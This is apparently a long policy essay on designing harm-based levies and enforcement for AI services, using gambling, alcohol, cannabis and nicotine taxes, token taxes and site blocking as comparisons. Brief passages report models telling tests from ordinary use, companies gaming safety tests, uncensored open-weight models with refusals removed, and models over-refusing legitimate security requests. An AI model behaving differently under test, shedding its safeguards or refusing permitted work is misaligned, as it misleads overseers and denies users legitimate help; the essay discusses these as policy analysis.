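Britain's statutory gambling levy, which began in April 2025, pays for research, prevention and treatment. According to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, online operators pay 1.1% of the previous year's gross gaming revenue. Casinos and betting shops pay 0.5%, bingo halls 0.2% and family arcades 0.1%. The rates take into account operating costs and the amount of harmful gambling linked to each activity, according to the law firm Harris Hagan's *White Paper Series*.

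That revenue is easy to measure because licensed companies already report it. But officials set the rates to raise £90–100 million a year, rather than deriving them from an estimate of harm. The rates they first proposed would have raised about £84 million, so they increased them slightly, according to the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024). The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. Online operators pay the same 1.1% whether they sell slot games or weekly football bets.

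Britain's much larger gambling duties do separate the two. The government first proposed a single rate for all online gambling, but most respondents objected, according to the UK government's *The Tax Treatment of Remote Gambling* (2025). One respondent warned that a single rate would lead bookmakers to push their sports customers towards casino games, which cost less to run. Another cited health service figures in which more than 40% of people who play online slots, bingo or casino games were "at risk", compared with under 15% of those who bet on horse races in person. The government therefore set a higher rate for online casino games than for online betting, saying it wanted to discourage companies from steering customers towards more harmful products.

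Setting rates by product causes disputes over which rate applies. Many betting shops have terminals where customers bet without dealing with staff, and the original proposal would have covered them. One bookmaker compared this to charging a different rate of sales tax at a supermarket's self-checkout. The government left the rate for bets in shops unchanged. A rate by product also gives the maker of a slot game no reason to slow it down, since a slower game is taxed at the same 40%.

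### Illinois's charge on every bet

Illinois taxes sportsbooks, the companies that take bets on sport, at 20% of their first $30 million of annual revenue after paying out winnings, and the rate climbs to 40% on revenue above $200 million. The rate rises with the size of the company, not the danger of its products. In July 2025 the state added a charge of 25 cents for each online bet, which rises to 50 cents after a company's first 20 million bets in a year.

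Charging by the bet makes some sense, because rapid, repeated play is a feature of the more harmful kinds of gambling. But sportsbooks soon changed their betting terms. FanDuel and DraftKings, the two largest, added a 50-cent fee to each bet, and BetRivers raised its minimum bet from $1 to $5, according to the betting site Hello Rookie's *Illinois Sports Betting Revenue Is Down 15%*. A 50-cent fee is 10% of a $5 bet but 0.1% of a $500 bet.

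Illinois gamblers placed 25.1% fewer bets in December 2025 than a year earlier, and the average bet rose from under $39 to over $50, according to the Daily Herald's *Gamblers placing fewer wagers in Illinois since new tax imposed* (2026). These figures do not prove the sportsbooks' lobbying group's claim that gamblers were increasing their stakes. For every 100 bets a year earlier, worth about $3,900, there were 75 in December 2025, worth about $3,770. If the 25 missing bets had averaged about $5, the remaining bets could have been the same size as before.

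DraftKings' figures for parlays are better evidence of larger stakes. A parlay combines several predictions into one bet with a bigger payout. In January 2026, the company took 29.3% fewer parlays than a year earlier but 10.3% more money on them, according to the trade site InGame (2026). Losing small bets could not have increased the total amount bet.

Illinois bettors placed fewer bets but did not lose less money. By March people were placing 27% fewer bets than a year earlier and staking about 7% less money, according to Axios' *Illinois saw fewer March Madness bets after new sportsbook tax* (2026). In April sportsbooks' taxable winnings were up 19.3%, although stakes were down 6.2% (Altruda, 2026). Winnings vary with luck from month to month, but across all forms of gambling Illinois bettors lost more than ever in the latest fiscal year, according to Dougherty's *Illinois tax revenue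 from gambling increased 19% last year* (2026). If harm rises with the amount people lose, the charge probably did little to reduce it.

The charge also fell heavily on Circa, which accepts large bets at thin margins. Circa earns about $2.50 a bet, so the 25-cent charge takes a tenth of its revenue. Its effective tax rate rose from 20% to 29.9%, according to InGame. Lawmakers had expected the charge to raise $40 million a year, but InGame reports that it raised $83.6 million in eight months.

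The lobbying group says the charge is pushing gamblers to illegal bookmakers. The state's figures cover only licensed bookmakers, so they can't show whether this is true. A bill to repeal the charge failed to pass the Illinois House before an April deadline.

### Strength, potency and relative danger

Alcohol is an easier case, because brewers already measure a drink's strength and print it on the label. Since August 2023 Britain has charged duty on the pure alcohol in a drink, at rates that rise with strength. At first, the duty per litre of pure alcohol was £21.01 for beer of 3.5% or more and £9.27 for weaker beer. The duty on a pint can was therefore about 42p at 3.5% and 18p at 3.4%. Several large brewers cut well-known lagers to 3.4%.

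The government wanted weaker beer and got some, but a brewer who cut strength from 3.5% to 3.4% saved 24p a pint, while one who cut it from 5% to 4%, a reduction ten times as large, saved only 12p. A stepped levy gives sellers a strong reason to get just below a step and little reason to go further.

New York tried to tax cannabis by its content of THC, the main intoxicating chemical. The rates per milligram were 0.5 cents for flower, 0.8 cents for concentrates and 3 cents for edibles, according to the Tax Stringer, an accountants' journal. A package with 100 milligrams of THC was taxed 50 cents as flower and $3 as an edible. Laboratories had to test the products, and distributors had to keep records by milligram and category. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul's Cannabis Tax Proposal Will Cut Costs, Aid Legal Sellers* reports that the governor's office estimated that abolishing the tax would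 save the state $6.5 million in its own record-keeping. It adds that reform would remove a reason for "lab shopping", or looking for a laboratory that gives a convenient result.

In June 2024 New York replaced its cannabis potency tax, which was based on a measure of risk, with a flat 9% tax on the wholesale price, partly to help legal shops compete with illegal ones. It had been one of a few states with a tax that Bloomberg Law's *NY Cannabis Excise Tax Good for Many, But Small Firms Lose Out* calls complicated and burdensome. The accountancy firm Anchin estimates that the earlier effective rate averaged about 35%, and says the burden discouraged customers from buying legally.

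In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015, the economists Frank Chaloupka and Kenneth Warner and the lawyer David Sweanor proposed taxing nicotine products according to their relative danger. Taxes would be highest on cigarettes and much lower on less harmful products, such as vapes, to give smokers a financial reason to switch. Later evidence from Minnesota, which taxed vapes at 95% of the wholesale price, supports the point about switching. Henry Saffer and colleagues estimated in 2020 that about 32,400 more adult smokers there would have quit without that tax.

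The harder part is deciding how dangerous each product is. The specialist estimates cited earlier mostly put vaping at 10% to 60% of the harm of smoking, so a proportional tax on vapes could reasonably vary sixfold. The British government considered a simpler system of three vaping duty rates based on nicotine strength, but chose a flat £2.20 per 10 millilitres from October 2026. It raised tobacco duty at the same time to keep vaping cheaper than smoking. These duties roughly rank vaping against smoking but don't rank vapes against each other.

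### What a state could charge AI companies for

AI has no agreed measure of risk equivalent to alcoholic strength. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in October 2026, lists taxes that American governments have proposed or could adopt. Ten would apply to data centres and ten to AI companies and their products, while the rest cover chips, data, automation and general reforms such as a wealth tax. None of the 34 rises with how dangerous a service is. The closest are taxes on particular activities, such as surveillance advertising and robotaxis.

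Profit would be a poor tax base for now because, as Ramzanali points out, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not make any. Revenue is harder to hide, but like Illinois's bands, it measures a company's size rather than the risk of its services. A free, ad-supported companion app might earn very little from the teenagers who use it most.

Faivre and Cen explain why proxies are poor guides to harm even when officials can measure them exactly. A gallon of water used in a dry region does more harm than one used in a wet region, so a uniform tax on data centres' water would charge some too much and others too little. They also warn that companies will relabel their work if the state taxes "AI activity", and may split up if it taxes companies above some size. One of their suggestions is to tax companies according to their marketing, so that a firm that advertises an AI product pays as an AI firm. This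 would be easy to apply to a companion app, but a seller could drop the word "girlfriend" from its advertisements without changing the product.

### Token taxes

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and companies already bill many customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a tax to that bill. At a rate of 10%, the government would collect 10 cents on each $1 of tokens. Because the tax would be a percentage of the price, it would avoid the flaw in California's fixed tax on cannabis growers.

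Irwin and colleagues propose a tax to replace revenue that governments may lose if AI takes over paid work, not to price dangerous services. It would fall only on final consumption, so a company that bought a model to serve other businesses would pay nothing. That exemption makes sense for raising revenue, but a levy on harm would have to cover business uses, such as a firm using a model to bombard strangers with sales calls.

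A provider could cheat by under-reporting its tokens, and only the provider can see everything the model generates, including hidden reasoning that never reaches the customer. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose that the cloud company whose machines run the model should check the count. It would start with a black-box audit, comparing the reported count with its own logs without looking inside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use for that type of model, with separate rates for different languages, since the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than others. As a last resort, the provider would have to undergo a white-box audit, opening its generating process to an outside auditor.

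Irwin and colleagues accept that the first two stages are unsolved problems, so a tax introduced today would depend on white-box audits, which companies resist to protect trade secrets. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) made some progress in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, developing a test that a third party can run by querying a provider repeatedly, and proving that it always detects misreporting eventually. But *Token Inflation* (2026) examined three auditing methods and found that a provider that controls the evidence can construct reports that pass, so audits can discourage overcharging but not guarantee an accurate bill.

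Both papers deal with providers that overstate their token counts to overcharge customers, whereas a provider evading a tax would understate them. Understating should be somewhat easier to catch, since the provider would have to report fewer tokens to the tax office than to its customers, and the tax office could ask a sample of customers for their invoices. The tax office also needs only a roughly correct total, not a correct bill for each customer.

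The proposal's main attraction is that it would collect the money where the customers are rather than where companies host the models, like Avi-Yonah's tax and Britain's gambling duties. If a user in Greece buys tokens from an American company with servers in Ireland, Greece gets the money. Faivre and Cen agree that consumption is harder to relocate than data centres, but note that a charge on tokens misses training and may lead companies to build their own models instead of buying access. Irwin and colleagues likewise treat companies that run open models internally as an unsolved problem. They also expect the United States to resist, as it did when it threatened tariffs over European digital services taxes, and suggest that groups of countries act together.

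A tax on computing, measured by the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform, would be easier to audit. Irwin and colleagues object that a provider could halve its tax by making a model twice as efficient, although the model would still do the same work and displace as many workers. The objection also applies to harm, because a chatbot that uses less computing can foster just as much dependence.

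### A companion chatbot and a model that finds software flaws

Tokens measure how much text a model handles, which often has little to do with how much harm it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lonely user's companion chatbot handles 1 million tokens a month, including the earlier conversation it rereads before each reply, and does the user $6 of harm. In the same month, a programmer's coding agent handles 99 million tokens and does $1 of harm to others. To raise $7, the total harm, the state would have to charge 7 cents per million tokens. The lonely user's chatbot would be charged 7 cents for $6 of harm, and the programmer's agent $6.93 for $1 of harm.

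The companion app's maker could also reduce even this small bill without helping anyone, by shortening the chatbot's replies or having it store a summary instead of reprocessing the whole conversation. The user might still talk to it for just as long.

A token tax misprices risk differently for a model that can find software flaws. A bank that has the model check all of its software might use a thousand times as many tokens as a thief who needs one way in, and so pay a thousand times as much tax for making itself safer. The closed model in the British tests described earlier cost about $15 per hacking task, so even a 100% token tax would add only about $15 to the cost of a break-in.

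The table compares the main bases for the two services.

| Base | Companion chatbot | Model that finds software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Misses free apps | Falls mostly on large, honest customers |
| Subscriptions | Same charge for an hour a month and five hours a day | Same charge for a hospital and a thief |
| Tokens | Low, because conversation is short | Highest for thorough security checks |
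| Computing used | Low, because small models can chat | Falls as models become more efficient |
| Type of service | Catches apps sold as companions, misses general assistants | Catches specialist tools, misses general coding models |
| Tested capability | Says little about dependence | Follows what the model can do, but not who uses it |
| Recorded incidents | Few cases, and often a disputed cause | Victims rarely know which model the attacker used |

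For the companion chatbot, a charge by type of service is the most workable of these, perhaps with a higher rate for long late-night sessions, which the provider can identify from its logs. It would still cause disputes over which services it covers, like the one over betting terminals, because many people also confide in general assistants. For the flaw-finding model, the volume of use does not distinguish defence from attack, so only a measure of what the model can do, or which requests it refuses, has much promise.

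Recorded incidents are the closest of these measures to actual harm, but they are rare. If a service causes one serious incident a year on average, it will have none in more than a third of years, and a charge based on last year's count would vary widely by chance. A company that investigates complaints thoroughly will also record more incidents than one that ignores them. The state could reduce this problem by charging less for incidents that a company reports itself than for those that somebody else discovers.

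### Charging for use or for training

In 2023, *Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)* proposed a small tax on each call to a language model, modelled on proposals to tax currency trades. A person chatting with a model makes few calls and can stop at any time. Slesinsky was worried about programs that run a model in a loop with nobody watching, and the tax would fall mostly on those.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that a charge on use falls on the wrong activity. Most calls are ordinary, useful and low in risk, he argued, while the greatest danger comes from training ever more powerful models, which the charge would not cover. Users could also avoid charges by packing more into each call, and would favour the most powerful model available because it gets more done per call. Mowshowitz would instead tax large training runs, at a rate that rises faster than their size. Such runs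 are easier to find than millions of scattered calls, and the tax would encourage people to use smaller models.

In Illinois, a charge per bet led to fewer and larger bets, which supports the prediction about packing more into each call. Slesinsky's distinction is also less useful now. Unsupervised loops have become a normal way to write software, so a large number of calls is no longer a sign of a dangerous experiment.

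But a tax on training would charge the same for a model whether its maker sold it as a tutor or as an artificial girlfriend, and a companion app's maker could avoid the tax entirely by using a small or older model. Harm from companions grows with use, so the charge has to fall on a particular kind of use rather than on calls in general. Mowshowitz's argument is most convincing for the danger he had in mind, a new model with abilities that nobody can take back. Even there, the size of a training run is an increasingly poor guide to risk, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

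Faivre and Cen object to pricing harms to rights because a charge implies that some violation is acceptable. This objection also rules out matching a levy to the risk of nudification, however accurately officials could count the images.

### Rates set by safety tests

The remaining possibility is to test a service and set its rate by the result, much as Avi-Yonah proposes. Faivre and Cen discuss a version of this in which companies that do well on benchmarks for safety, fairness or privacy pay less tax or none. They warn that companies may pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk much.

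The incentives a levy creates depend on what the state tests. If officials measured the raw ability to find flaws, Anthropic would pay the same for Fable as for its less filtered version, Mythos, and would have no financial reason to build the filters. It would have a reason to make its models worse at security work, or at least worse in the test. If officials tested each product as customers receive it, Anthropic would pay less for Fable. But the levy would be lowest for a model that refuses every question about security, and that model would be useless to people like the Hugging Face investigators whom Claude turned away in July. The test would therefore also need to include legitimate requests, with a charge for refusing them.

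Suppose testers send a model 400 harmful requests, it answers 5% of them, and the annual levy is $10 million multiplied by that share. The company owes $500,000. If a better filter halves the share, the company saves $250,000 a year, so it will install the filter if that costs less. If models below 5% were exempt instead, a company at 5.1% would do just enough to reach 4.9%, like the brewers who stopped at 3.4%. A smooth rate is better, but it gives companies a reason to fake even small reductions, because each one saves money.

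The easiest way to game the levy is to repeat the test. With 400 requests, chance will often move the result by a percentage point in either direction. A company that commissioned five tests of the same model and submitted the lowest score would report a little under 4% on average, which would cut its bill by more than a fifth with no change to the product. New York's reformers had the same worry about cannabis laboratories. The state can prevent this by choosing the laboratory itself and counting every test.

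Companies can also lower their measured risk without lowering the actual risk. Many European countries tax cars by the carbon dioxide they emit in a laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that in 2001 new European cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the test, and in 2015 about 42% more. Carmakers could legally create most of that gap. Volkswagen went further and wrote software that recognised the test and reduced its diesel engines' pollution only during it. An AI model might do something similar even if nobody intended it to, since Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use.

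Keeping the test questions secret would help, and so would using requests copied from real misuse. For companion chatbots, testers could play users in distress and count the replies that encourage self-harm. They could not detect dependence that way, because it builds up over months of conversations that each look harmless. To detect it, officials would have to follow real users, or compare customers whom the company had randomly given different versions of the app.

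A good score also goes out of date with the next update, and a company could loosen its filters the day after the inspection. Testers would do better to return unannounced and use ordinary customer accounts that the company cannot identify as theirs.

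## Whether unlicensed suppliers can be reached

Even a well-designed levy or ban has little effect if customers can easily buy from sellers who ignore it. Most unlicensed sellers are abroad, so officials rarely prosecute them and instead put pressure on the companies that connect them with customers, such as internet providers, banks, app stores and search engines. Gambling regulators have the longest record of doing this.

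### Blocking gambling sites

The cheapest method is DNS blocking. When someone enters a web address, their internet provider looks up which machine holds the site. If the provider blocks the address, it sends them to a warning page instead. People can get round the block by using a VPN or another company's lookup service.

Australia has published the most useful figures. In 2020–21 the communications regulator, ACMA (2021), identified the 56 offshore casinos it considered most harmful to Australians. One left the market, and internet providers blocked the other 55, along with copies that the owners put up at new addresses. By June 2021 most of the 55 had lost at least 90% of their Australian visitors. Visits to one of them fell from about 1.1 million a month to under 32,000, although its owner kept launching copies.

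ACMA concludes that many customers do not follow a casino to its new address. That is probably true, but ACMA's figures cover only the casinos it had targeted, so they would miss players who moved to a different offshore casino. The figures come from a firm that estimates web traffic and, like the British figures for pornographic sites, leave out people who use a VPN. Total spending is too uncertain to show whether offshore gambling fell, because the two estimates ACMA quotes for 2020, A$237 million and almost A$1.5 billion, differ sixfold.

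Blocking also has to continue indefinitely. Australian providers had blocked 340 gambling sites by November 2021, and *The ACMA blocks 8 new illegal online gambling websites* (Winston, 2026) gives a total of 1,564 by March 2026. The pace has risen from about 14 sites a month to about 24.

Norway began DNS blocking of unlicensed gambling sites on 1 January 2025 because they carry a higher risk of harm and usually lack protective tools, according to the Norwegian Gambling Authority's *DNS blocking in Norway*. By April it had blocked 57 sites run by 23 companies (Vixio, *Norwegian Regulator Puts New Powers To Use Blocking 57 Websites*, 2025). In *Norway to DNS block websites* (2023), the lawyer Mollan predicted that blocking alone would do little to reduce foreign companies' market share.

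There is little evidence yet on whether Mollan was right. The Norwegian regulator credits its enforcement for a fall in offshore gambling and an 11% rise in the number of people playing with the state company, Norsk Tipping, according to Focus Gaming News' *Is Norway winning its war on unlicensed gambling?* The rise in players came in 2024, before the first block, though the threat of blocking may have contributed. Officials began warning foreign companies in autumn 2024, and several large ones started to withdraw before any block took effect, according to Simonsen Vogt Wiig's *Gambling law update*. Companies that leave after a warning are probably more respectable and have licences to protect elsewhere, so the offshore sites that remain may be worse on average.

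Research on film and music piracy suggests that blocking might work better when it covers many sites at once. Brett Danaher and colleagues studied British internet users after courts ordered providers to block pirate sites. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly moved to other pirate sites and did not use legal services more. When providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014, piracy fell, and the affected users' visits to paid legal streaming services rose by roughly a tenth. Blocking many sites made piracy more trouble, and people had a legal service to go to. AI users would also have a legal service under a tax, but not under a complete ban.

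### Companies that sellers depend on

ACMA (2025) now prefers to have a site's hosting company or domain registrar take it down. Even VPN users cannot reach a site that has been taken down, and the regulator avoids the expense of a blocking request.

ACMA also approaches the companies that supply casinos with games. It wrote to 63 suppliers whose games appeared on a casino run by a persistent offender, warning that they might be accessories to its offences. Twenty-seven promised to act at once, and seven more removed their games or blocked Australians from playing them. Many games suppliers hold licences in other countries, which gives them a reason to cooperate with a regulator that has no direct power over them. ACMA does not report whether the casino lost players as a result.

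Less is known about blocking payments. Offshore casinos have been taking deposits through PayID, an Australia-only bank transfer system, so someone must be holding Australian bank accounts for them. ACMA shares what it learns about these accounts with banks and Australia's financial crime agency, but this work is still under way.

The United States tried a payment ban earlier, when Congress forbade payment companies to process unlawful online bets in October 2006. The ban led PartyGaming, the company most worried about breaking the law, to leave the American market that month. PartyGaming was listed in London and ran the largest poker site. PokerStars, a privately owned rival, stayed and took over much of the business until federal prosecutors forced it out in 2011.

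Search engines and app stores affect whether new customers find a service. Google agreed to remove some illegal casinos from its Australian search results. In July 2024 it reported that changes to its rankings had cut exposure to explicit images by more than 70% in searches for fake explicit pictures of named people. Google's figure does not measure how many searchers found such pictures elsewhere.

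In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress people, and both companies removed some of them. Removal stops new customers from installing an app but does not delete it from phones that already have it. When Apple and Google dropped TikTok from their American stores for almost four weeks in early 2025, existing users kept watching. A companion chatbot that runs on its seller's servers would likewise keep working after removal until somebody blocked the connection or the payments.

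Nudification sites depend on large companies too. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 of them in 2025 and found that 62 used hosting or content delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare. These two companies could therefore disrupt most of the sites in a day. The owners could look for other hosts, but each move takes time and money, and some customers would not follow.

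### Card companies and Civitai

Card companies can change what a website publishes without a law or a court order, because few commercial sites can operate without card payments. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after reports that it carried videos of rape and child abuse. Within days Pornhub removed all videos from unverified uploaders, most of its library of about 13 million.

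Civitai, the image-model site, came under similar pressure in 2025. It tightened its content rules in April to satisfy payment companies, but its card processor withdrew in May anyway. Civitai said the processor was unwilling to serve a site that combined generative AI with adult material, even when the material was legal. That month Civitai also banned models made to imitate real people, citing new American and European laws and the payment problem.

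Payment pressure on Civitai had mixed results. The site stayed open and took other forms of payment, and its users kept adding sexual models at about the same rate. The ban on models that imitate real people was more valuable, though volunteers copied thousands of them to other sites. Payment pressure also works only on sites that need the money, so it would not affect an archive that charges nothing and has no card processor.

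### Downloads need no resupply

Police have fewer chances to stop someone from getting an uncensored model than to stop a smoker from buying illegal cigarettes, because the model has to be obtained only once, while the smoker needs a new pack every few days. That frequent need also means that a raid on an illegal cigarette seller affects smoking almost at once.

Suppose 20,000 people have an uncensored model at home. Each month 1,000 more people download one and 5% of existing users lose interest, so the total stays constant. If the state makes the models harder to find and only 500 people a month download one, the number of users falls slowly, to about 15,400 after a year, and approaches 10,000 only after several years. By contrast, halving the supply of illegal cigarettes would roughly halve their use within weeks. The figures are invented, but the delay occurs whenever people keep what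 they have downloaded, so blocking would look nearly useless if it were evaluated after three months.

Deleting a model at its source may not stop new downloads. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face, but other users already had the files and uploaded them again.

Downloaded models become outdated, which brings some users back to download sites, where officials can act. Companies use newer models to find and fix their security weaknesses, so serious attackers probably want a new model every few months. People who want conversation or doctored photographs can keep using old models, so restricting downloads should do more over time against hacking than against nudification or dependence.

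### Who copies uncensored models

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) shows where such restrictions might work. The research firm searched Hugging Face for text models that people had altered to remove refusals, covering those that appeared between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 copies per original. The copies are usually compressed to run on ordinary computers.

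At least 1,055 accounts made the originals, and 61% of them published only one. Copying is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and the busiest alone made 36%.

10a Labs concludes that removing an original model does little, because copies remain in other accounts and on other sites. One of the three accounts that had copied the most models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. It had published 936 copies, about 11% of the total. 10a Labs reports that other people still have copies of that account's models, but does not say how many of the models are still available or whether users found them any harder to get.

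The concentration could also help enforcement. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub built on uncensored models. Of these, 43% mention Ollama, a free program that fetches and runs AI models, and only 14% refer to direct downloads from Hugging Face. A single family of models serves 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's catalogue includes it. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, and the rise began several months before the output of uncensored models jumped. Developers seem to use whatever is easiest to install, so removing uncensored models from one or two catalogues might deter more people than deleting hundreds of originals.

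That is a reasonable inference, but the study counts files and applications, not users, and a large share of copies may not mean a large share of users. Most of the applications look tiny. Together they have about 11,600 "stars" (GitHub's bookmarks), an average of seven each. Other copiers could take over from the three largest, since about 1,000 accounts already do the same work. An AI model sorted the search results without a human check, and the search did not cover Chinese sharing sites.

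Some sellers of uncensored models are easier to reach. 10a Labs describes a company that paid a developer to make such a model and sells access to it by the token. Like any other business, the company has customers and bank accounts, so a state could license, tax or close it.

### Rules that stop at the border

A country can enforce a levy or a ban by itself when sellers want something it controls, such as its customers' bank cards, its app stores or permission to do other business there. Large markets have the most power to do this. According to ProMarket, a publication on the economics of competition, governments brought their merger rules closer together partly because one country can block a large international merger, at great cost to the companies. Similarly, a company whose subscription chatbot has millions of users in the European Union will usually pay a levy or remove a feature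 to keep them. A levy on local customers also depends less on neighbouring countries than a tax on data centres, which Faivre and Cen think works better if several jurisdictions adopt it together.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that basic agreement among the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction would do much to stop companies from shopping for lenient rules, even if other countries did not join. This is plausible for laboratories that sell access to their models, since avoiding the rules would mean giving up most of their richest customers. It is less plausible for models whose weights are published. Chinese models were the basis for 1% of the new uncensored models, copies and related files that 10a Labs found in early 2024, and for 43% to 55% since spring 2025. The agreement would have to include China to cover these. Most of the others are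 based on models from Western developers, whose older models are already public.

Countries may also choose different policies because each considers mainly the harm to itself. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Mideksa and Weitzman (2019) extend Weitzman's comparison of levies and limits to several countries whose pollution harms one another. They find that when uncertainties in different countries are unrelated, each country acting in its own interest should still follow Weitzman's original rule, counting only its own costs and benefits.

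In the hospital switchboard example, one more call caused 3q dollars of harm, and a cap beat a flat levy by $16,000 a day. Suppose the company calls hospitals in four countries equally, and only its home country sets a rule. One more call then causes 0.75q dollars of harm at home, so Weitzman's formula favours the levy by $2,000 a day if only that harm is counted. The home country would choose the levy, even though a cap is better for the four countries together. The other three would suffer most of the damage on days when the company made 10,000 calls or more.

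Mideksa (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about pollution in general. Countries acting alone tend to choose levies even when limits would be better for everyone, because a levy lets the quantity of pollution vary and other countries bear part of the resulting risk. Both papers concern pollution that crosses borders. AI customers can also use suppliers abroad, which would weaken a domestic limit as well as a domestic levy.

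Governments also have their own industries to protect. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold examine how countries and companies use AI rules strategically in international competition. A country whose laboratories publish popular open models gains influence from them while much of the misuse happens abroad, so it has little reason to help other countries restrict those models.

Restrictions may even send customers to foreign suppliers. A Lawfare commentary on the American export controls of June 2026 argues that foreign businesses now see dependence on American AI as a risk, and that open Chinese models are the easiest alternatives. It mentions that Singapore's national model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, both build on Alibaba's Qwen. But both projects had chosen Qwen by 2025, so the June controls cannot explain their choice. They probably chose it for its price,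 its quality and the freedom to adapt it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that coordination between countries can involve long negotiations and leave them less room to try different rules. That is a serious drawback here, because the quickest way to learn how a graduated levy on AI services works would be for a few countries to go first. A levy on companion chatbots is the best candidate because the harm falls mainly on the country's own residents, the seller usually wants to stay in the app stores, and a user who leaves loses a familiar character.

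### Privacy and lawful use

Precise blocking requires more surveillance. DNS blocking can't single out one page on a site. Blocking by IP address is harder to evade, but it may also block many unrelated sites that share the address. To block a single page, a provider has to inspect what its customers send and receive. Mistakes are common even with the simpler methods. In October 2024, Italy's anti-piracy system blocked part of Google Drive for several hours. Greek internet providers, given an official list of gambling sites to block, blocked between 22% and 100% of it, and the list included a few sites that had nothing to do with gambling.

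Pressure on payment companies tends to remove legal material along with the illegal. In July 2025 the game shop Itch.io hid all its adult games from search after a campaign aimed at payment companies, because it had no time to check which games broke those companies' rules. The developers had broken no law and had no court to appeal to. A state that relies on card companies should at least publish a list of unlawful sellers and let those sellers challenge it.

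Uncensored models also have lawful uses. 10a Labs classed 25% of the applications it found as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve honest or harmful purposes. Novelists, security testers and people who want privacy use such models, and many more people run ordinary models on Ollama. Removing particular models from Ollama's catalogue would inconvenience few of its users, but banning the program would hurt many.

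The remaining step would be to search people's own computers, which would be far more intrusive than any of these. In 2021 Apple proposed checking photographs on iPhones for known images of child abuse before uploading them to its online storage. Security researchers and privacy groups objected that governments could use the same system to look for other things, and Apple dropped the plan the next year. If scanning for child abuse images met that resistance, a state is unlikely to win support for scanning for language models.

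### What each policy needs

A levy can work with less enforcement than a ban because it leaves users a legal choice. In the earlier example, a licensed AI assistant left its user $40 a month better off, compared with $22 for the best unlicensed service and $42 for a model run at home. The table shows how much extra trouble, measured in dollars a month, the state would have to add to each unlicensed option to keep that user from choosing it.

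| Policy | Unlicensed service | Model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Licence that the user qualifies for, no levy | none | $2 |
| Levy of $10 a month | none | $12 |
| Levy of $25 a month | $7 | $27 |
| Ban, or a licence that the user is refused | $22 | $42 |

Blocking sites and payments might well add inconvenience equivalent to $7 a month for users of an unlicensed service, and might add $22 if officials kept up the effort. No acceptable tool adds much inconvenience for someone who already has a model at home. But that model ages, and under a levy the user will pay for the licensed assistant and stop using the old model once the licensed one has improved enough. A ban leaves no licensed assistant to return to, so the user has a reason to keep the old model as long as it is useful at all.

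A ban is simpler for the companies that have to enforce it, such as banks and app stores. They can refuse every seller of a banned service, whereas under a levy or licence they have to know which sellers have paid or qualified. A public register of approved sellers, like those some gambling regulators publish, would solve most of that problem.

The last row of the table applies to people, such as thieves, whose requests every licensed service refuses, even if the state taxes the service instead of banning it. A state that chooses a levy for companion chatbots will still need to block sites, put pressure on hosting companies and prosecute offenders to deal with nudification and intrusion.
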